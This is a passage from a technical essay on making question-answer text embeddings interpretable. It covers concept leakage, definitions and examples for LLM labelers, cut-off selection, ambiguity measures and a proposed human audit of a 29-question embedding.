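Parisini and colleagues also found that some leaky models respond well when users correct their concepts. They conclude that a good response doesn't rule out leakage, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga takes it as evidence that the leakage does little harm. Much of the dispute is therefore about what an interpretable model should be able to do. If users want accurate predictions and the ability to correct mistakes, Espinosa Zarlenga's results are a strong argument for tolerating leakage.

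They are less reassuring for someone who wants to know what a column means. A model can get a high concept score even when its concept dimensions carry a lot of extra information, as the experiment with simple objects showed. But the bird model suggests a useful design, because its unnamed values can hold that extra information. Designers of a question-answer embedding could likewise add unlabelled dimensions instead of letting the labelled ones encode whatever the questions miss.

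### Which routes are open in a question-answer embedding

In the basic design, a language model with fixed weights answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. Fitting the regression changes the coefficients on the columns but not the answers in them, so training for prediction can't add information to a column.

If training could change the answers, it would probably create strong pressure toward leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with an incomplete list of concepts than with a complete one in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the head was a weighted sum but the target depended on the concepts in a more complicated way. A brain model that adds up the answers to 35 questions probably has both an incomplete list and too simple a head.

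Several changes to the basic design could let extra information in. The table shows which of these changes researchers tested for leakage in the studies discussed here.

| Change | Evidence on leakage |
|---|---|
| Choose questions by how well they predict | Effect on prediction only |
| Use probabilities instead of yes/no answers | Leakage in small networks (Lockhart and colleagues) and with CLIP's similarity scores (Debole and colleagues); for language models, effect on prediction only |
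| Choose cut-offs by how well they predict | Effect on prediction only |
| Train the answerer on the target | Leakage in concept bottleneck models (Parisini and colleagues), not language models |

Choosing questions by how well they predict does not change any column, but it can favour an odd interpretation of the wording. Training the encoder has a similar effect, but selection is more limited because the designer can only pick from existing columns.

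Using probabilities is the change with the most direct evidence. It slightly raised QA-Emb's average score after distillation and improved predictions in the chest X-ray study. Such gains could come from leakage, legitimate doubt about borderline texts, or both, and a prediction score can't distinguish these causes. Parisini and colleagues expect leakage in models that take concept scores from a large pretrained model, and recommend measuring it on datasets with human concept labels.

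The four groups of points from Lockhart and colleagues show how moving a cut-off can make target predictions more accurate but concept answers less accurate. Suppose the groups are equally large and don't overlap. With a cut-off of 0.5, all the concept answers are right, but the target prediction is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If the designer lowers the cut-off until the second group also gets a yes, only the first group, whose target is A, still gets a no. Predicting A for every no and B for every yes is then right 75% of the time, but a quarter of the concept answers are now wrong.

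Training the answerer on the target carries the greatest risk, because it is equivalent to joint training. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, giving more weight to concept accuracy reduced leakage but never removed it, and too much weight could harm the target prediction or increase leakage again. Their networks used soft values and were much smaller than a language model, so the size of the effect may differ. A designer training an answerer this way could have readers answer the questions for a sample of texts, including borderline ones, and check whether training moves the model's answers away from the readers' answers.

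## Definitions, examples and measured cut-offs as remedies

When readers and the answerer judge borderline texts differently, a designer can give both a definition, show readers how the answerer decides close cases, move the cut-off, or rewrite the list of questions. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from political science, where researchers write codebooks that define each category for the people who label texts. Many of them now give the same codebooks to language models.

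### Attaching a definition to the question

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) explain why a model needs more than a category's name. One project counts a rally in support of a person as a protest and another doesn't, so the word "protest" alone doesn't specify which rule to apply. They recommend adding a short definition, clarifications of what does and doesn't count, and examples of both.

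A clarification of the location question might read, "Answer yes for any place with a proper name, and for any building or room that belongs to a particular person. Answer no for all other places." This settles "in Europe" and "at my mother's" as yes and "somewhere up north" as no. But "back in our hotel room" is now doubtful, because guests occupy a room without owning it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the same problem with "harmful". Specifying emotional harm removes the ambiguity, but whether a particular case counts can still be unclear. A longer definition leaves fewer doubtful texts, but its words also have borderline cases.

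Definitions can help models a lot when the categories are specialised. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open models could sort what one political actor did to another into 15 categories. With only the category names, the average F1 score across categories was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. One of these rules says that peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not as military mobilisation.

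The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook, which should not affect the answers. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, but 21.2% of the answers changed. Asking each question in a separate prompt, with only its own definition, would avoid this problem.

The gain is smaller with everyday words. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language. Adding the right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors, and only 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence.

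The definitions did change the models' answers, however. When the researchers supplied a narrow definition from another collection, the models answered yes too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they answered yes too often, by 9 to 13 points. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it could not be used to detect a wrong definition. Accuracy was not a reliable sign either, since it was 82.6% with one of the wrong definitions, slightly higher than with the right ones.

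In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test by moving each definition to a different category name. On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definition for 11% of texts and kept the name's original meaning for 56%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also used the original meaning more often than the new one on all three datasets. These results are a reason to check that a definition changes the answers before printing it next to a dimension, although both models are old by now and giving "march" the definition of "rally" is a much stranger request than adjusting a boundary.

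Training can make the original meanings harder to change. After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on human-labelled texts, the models kept those meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often. A distilled model that answers questions, like that of Sun and colleagues, never receives the question's wording, so a new definition has no effect until the designer relabels the sample texts and retrains the model.

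The most encouraging evidence for human readers comes from Schober and Conrad, who found that accuracy on complicated cases rose from 28% to 87% when interviewers could explain terms. But readers who have only a written definition can't ask follow-up questions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders, who had several rounds of training, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained coders had probably settled many doubtful cases in discussion without writing down what they decided.

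Some of these gaps can be repaired. In the credit codebook, one rule treated statements with "must" or "should" as purely descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. After Tai and Li resolved this conflict, Llama's F1 score on new texts rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for statements that share credit. A further revision, written to fix the errors of a second model, Gemma, raised Gemma's score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

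The wording that works best for a model may also not work best for a person. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models produced better labels with codebooks that models had revised with some expert input than with a codebook that experts had refined for months. The researchers warn that a codebook written for models may be less readable for people. An embedding needs one definition that works for both models and people, so a designer has to test it on both.

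Another drawback of definitions is their length. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith used has 1,614 words for 12 categories, or about 135 per category. At that rate, definitions for 29 questions would take about 3,900 words, which a researcher can read in a quarter of an hour, but definitions for the 9,614 questions of Sun and colleagues would take about 1.3 million words.

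### Showing readers the close cases

A designer can also show readers borderline examples without changing the answers. For the location question, the reader might see five texts that only just got a yes and five that only just got a no. If "at my mother's" and "in the kitchen" are in the first group and "somewhere up north" is in the second, she learns more about what counts as a location than she could from the question's wording. Predictive fidelity is unaffected because the columns stay the same.

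Mishra and colleagues tested examples on models, not readers, but their results suggest how to choose examples for readers. They reassigned every definition and scored Mistral-7B's answers against the new meanings. The model scored below 0.03 when the examples in the prompt kept their old labels. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

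The best examples were those most similar to the text in question. On party manifestos, the eight most similar examples worked better than 98 examples spread evenly across the categories, and random examples made the results worse. On two of the three datasets, copying the most common label among the similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. A reader could use examples the same way, by finding the one closest to her text and assuming that the answerer treated both alike. An interface that looks up similar texts would therefore probably help her more than a fixed list of ten.

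Examples can't fully determine a rule, since many rules fit the same ten answers. They can also show that there is no consistent rule, if the answerer accepts one relative's house and rejects the next. Reading them takes time. Ten examples for each of 29 questions is 290 short texts, and ten for each of the 449 questions that an average pair of texts shares in CQG-MBQA is 4,490.

A simple, direct test would show one group of readers the question alone and another group the question with the close cases, then ask both to predict the answerer's answers to new borderline texts. The difference in reading agreement between the groups would measure how much the examples help.

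### Matching the cut-off to human answers

Oda and colleagues got their best benchmark scores with a cut-off near 0.3. A designer who cares more about agreement with human readers can instead have people answer the questions for a sample of texts and choose the cut-off at which the model's answers most often match theirs. The designer should choose the cut-off on half of the sample and measure agreement on the other half, because agreement will look too high on the texts used to choose it. Oda and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every question, but people may be stricter than the model about locations and more lenient about dialogue, so each question needs its own cut-off.

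A cut-off can make the answerer stricter or more lenient, but it can't change which texts the model scores highest. For example, if a reader accepts only places with names but the model gives unnamed places higher scores, moving the cut-off won't fix the mismatch.

| Text | Model's probability of yes | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| we flew to Vienna | 0.97 | yes |
| lunch at my mother's | 0.55 | no |
| she stood in the kitchen | 0.45 | no |
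| we travelled around Europe | 0.40 | yes |

No cut-off matches her on all four texts. The best ones, anywhere between 0.55 and 0.97, get three right and Europe wrong. To get Europe right too, the designer would have to change the order of the scores, for example by adding a definition.

The earlier example of 1,000 texts shows roughly how much a new cut-off or definition could affect prediction accuracy if it made the answerer follow the reader's rule exactly. If the brain responds to borderline texts as it does to clear yes texts, the column's correlation with the response falls by 19%, for instance from 0.12 to just under 0.10. If the brain responds to them as it does to clear no texts, the correlation rises by 23%. The designer can't know in advance which will happen, and in a full model the overlapping questions would make either change smaller.

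Most of the effort goes into collecting the human answers. A single reader would have to make about 1.4 million judgments to cover a hundred texts for each of the 13,914 questions at the most detailed level of Oda and colleagues' hierarchy. The resulting cut-offs would also fit only readers who share that person's standard.

### Splitting or dropping questions

If people disagree about a question because it combines two things, a designer can ask about each separately. "Does the input mention a specific location?" could become "Does the input name a place?" and "Does the input describe a particular place without naming it?" Readers might still disagree about whether describing a place counts as mentioning a location, but they can interpret the two questions' weights without settling that.

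Splitting needn't reduce the fit to the training data. If every text with a yes to the old question gets a yes to exactly one of the new ones, the old column is the sum of the new columns:

l = a + b, so wl = wa + wb

Giving both new questions the old weight w reproduces the old predictions, so least squares will fit at least as well as before. With those weights, however, the ridge regression penalty on this part of the model rises from w² to 2w². The extra column also gives the model more opportunity to fit noise. Narrower questions get fewer yes answers. Oda and colleagues found that, at a cut-off of 0.7, specific questions tended to score lower than the same number of general ones.

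Tang and colleagues tried to get precise questions from the start by using a medical ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts. They sorted five million paragraphs of medical research into 2,500 groups, then used software to find the medical terms in each group and link them to the Unified Medical Language System, which gives synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" a single identifier. The model that wrote the questions for a group received descriptions of these concepts along with sample texts.

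The concepts raised the text similarity score from 57.77 to 61.88 and the retrieval score from 30.94 to 32.15 in the version with trained classifiers. In the training-free version with its adjustment for variety, they raised similarity from 74.32 to 79.66 and retrieval from 37.69 to 41.10. These scores measure prediction and don't show whether readers understand the questions better.

Tang and colleagues write that they removed ambiguous questions, but their filter works like that of Sun and colleagues and doesn't measure whether people interpret a question differently. They used the concept descriptions only to write the questions. Attaching the descriptions to the finished dimensions too would take little work and give readers a definition. An ontology can identify which concept a term refers to, but often not the cut-off for applying it. For example, American guidelines diagnose high blood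 pressure from 130 over 80, while European ones start at 140 over 90.

Dropping a disputed question is the simplest remedy. It barely lowers the prediction score when thousands of other questions overlap with it. Sun and colleagues, for example, removed 7,693 questions and the score fell by 0.13 points. With only 29 questions, each one matters more. Removing the location question could also raise the weight of a related one, such as a question about travel.

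### Finding vague questions in advance

Before splitting or dropping questions, a designer needs to know which ones people disagree about. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that scores rules in laws and policies by how much people disagree when applying them to specific cases. It could be adapted to score questions.

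Each rater says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. "Permits" without "prohibits" counts as 1, the reverse counts as 0, and anything else counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the average across raters, the disagreement about the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The value of d is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's score is the average of d over all cases. For an embedding, the question would replace the rule and the texts would replace the cases. If 27 of 30 people say that "at my mother's" should get a yes and 3 say no, d is 0.36. If 20 say yes and 10 say no, d is 0.89.

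The score is also 1 if all 30 people are individually undecided. Dong and colleagues show how to separate this case from disagreement between people who are sure of their answers. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. In a study by Chen and Zhang that Dong and colleagues cite, extra context helped people who were unsure, while discussion helped people who disagreed.

To save money, Dong and colleagues also had language models invent the cases and stand in for the human raters. They compared the results with human ratings of 20 university policies on free speech. The rank correlation was 0.48, and a standard approximation for 20 items gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.76 for the true correlation. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended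 order.

Simulated raters could therefore help decide which questions to check first. A low score isn't a good reason to skip a question, because the simulated raters may share the answerer's habits and miss the same disagreements. The scores are also relative, so they can rank the questions in one embedding but can't show that any of them is clear.

### An audit of a 29-question embedding

The 29-question embedding of Benara and colleagues is small enough for people to check. For each question, a designer could select 100 texts near the answerer's cut-off and have three people answer the question for each text without seeing the model's answer. That takes 29 × 100 × 3 = 8,700 judgments. Adding ten clear yes texts and ten clear no texts per question takes another 1,740. The three people should see the same ten words as the answerer, because otherwise differences in context will look like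 differences in rules.

Dong and colleagues paid participants $6 to judge 40 policy-case pairs, and half finished within 18 minutes. At that rate, the 10,440 judgments would cost about $1,570 and take 78 hours of readers' time. Ten-word fragments are probably quicker to judge than policies.

Texts near the model's cut-off are not always the ones people find doubtful. GPT-4 was almost certain about many insurance disputes that divided people, and the models Casanova and colleagues tested were confident even with the wrong definition. The 100 texts should therefore include some that people disagree about, whatever the model's probability, and the designer should report the results for these separately.

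Finding such texts takes a pilot study with different readers. If the same three people selected and judged the texts, the result would be fixed in advance, because whenever three people split on a yes/no question, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. If the pilot texts are sampled at random and 15% of them divide readers evenly, two pilot readers will disagree on about 7.5% of the sample, so finding 30 disputed texts takes about 400 texts and 800 judgments for each question. Having someone first pick out texts that look doubtful would reduce the number of judgments.

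Suppose one reader agrees with the answerer on 40 of the 100 texts. The approximate 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100)

or roughly 30% to 50%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank questions that differ by a few points. Halving the width would take about 400 texts. Adding readers doesn't have the same effect, since their answers to the same text are related. For a subset of 30 disputed texts, the interval around 40% is about 25% to 58%.

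For each question, the designer should calculate how often the readers agree with the answerer, on average, and how often pairs of readers agree with each other.

| Readers with each other | Readers with the answerer | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Everyone applies a similar rule to these texts | Keep the question |
| High | Low | The answerer has a different rule or makes mistakes | Definition, new cut-off or close cases |
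| Low | Low | The question is vague or ambiguous | Definition, splitting or dropping |
| Low | Fairly high | The answerer follows the majority | State whose rule it follows, or split |

The last row says "fairly high" because disagreement among readers limits how often they can agree with the answerer. When three readers split on a text, the answerer can agree with at most two of them. If R is the average agreement between pairs of readers, their average agreement with the answerer can't exceed (1 + R)/2, so if R is 60%, the limit is 80%. The designer should also report each reader's agreement with the answerer, because an average of 60% could come from three readers near 60% or from one at 90% and two at 45%.

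The clear texts help explain a low score in the second row. If the answerer gets these wrong too, it is making mistakes, and a better model may be enough to fix them. If it gets them right, the designer can look for a pattern in the borderline disagreements, such as answering yes for every kitchen. Tai and Li reviewed five to ten texts for each pattern of errors. They changed the codebook only when the same flaw in its wording explained most of the errors, and left it alone when the human labels were inconsistent or the fix would have required a new rule.

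After any change, the designer has to repeat the audit with new texts and readers, and fit the brain model again to see how much the change reduced prediction accuracy. Tai and Li caution that a better score on new texts shows only that the model reproduces the existing labels more easily. They recommend having independent readers apply both the old and new wording to find out whether a revision also helps people.
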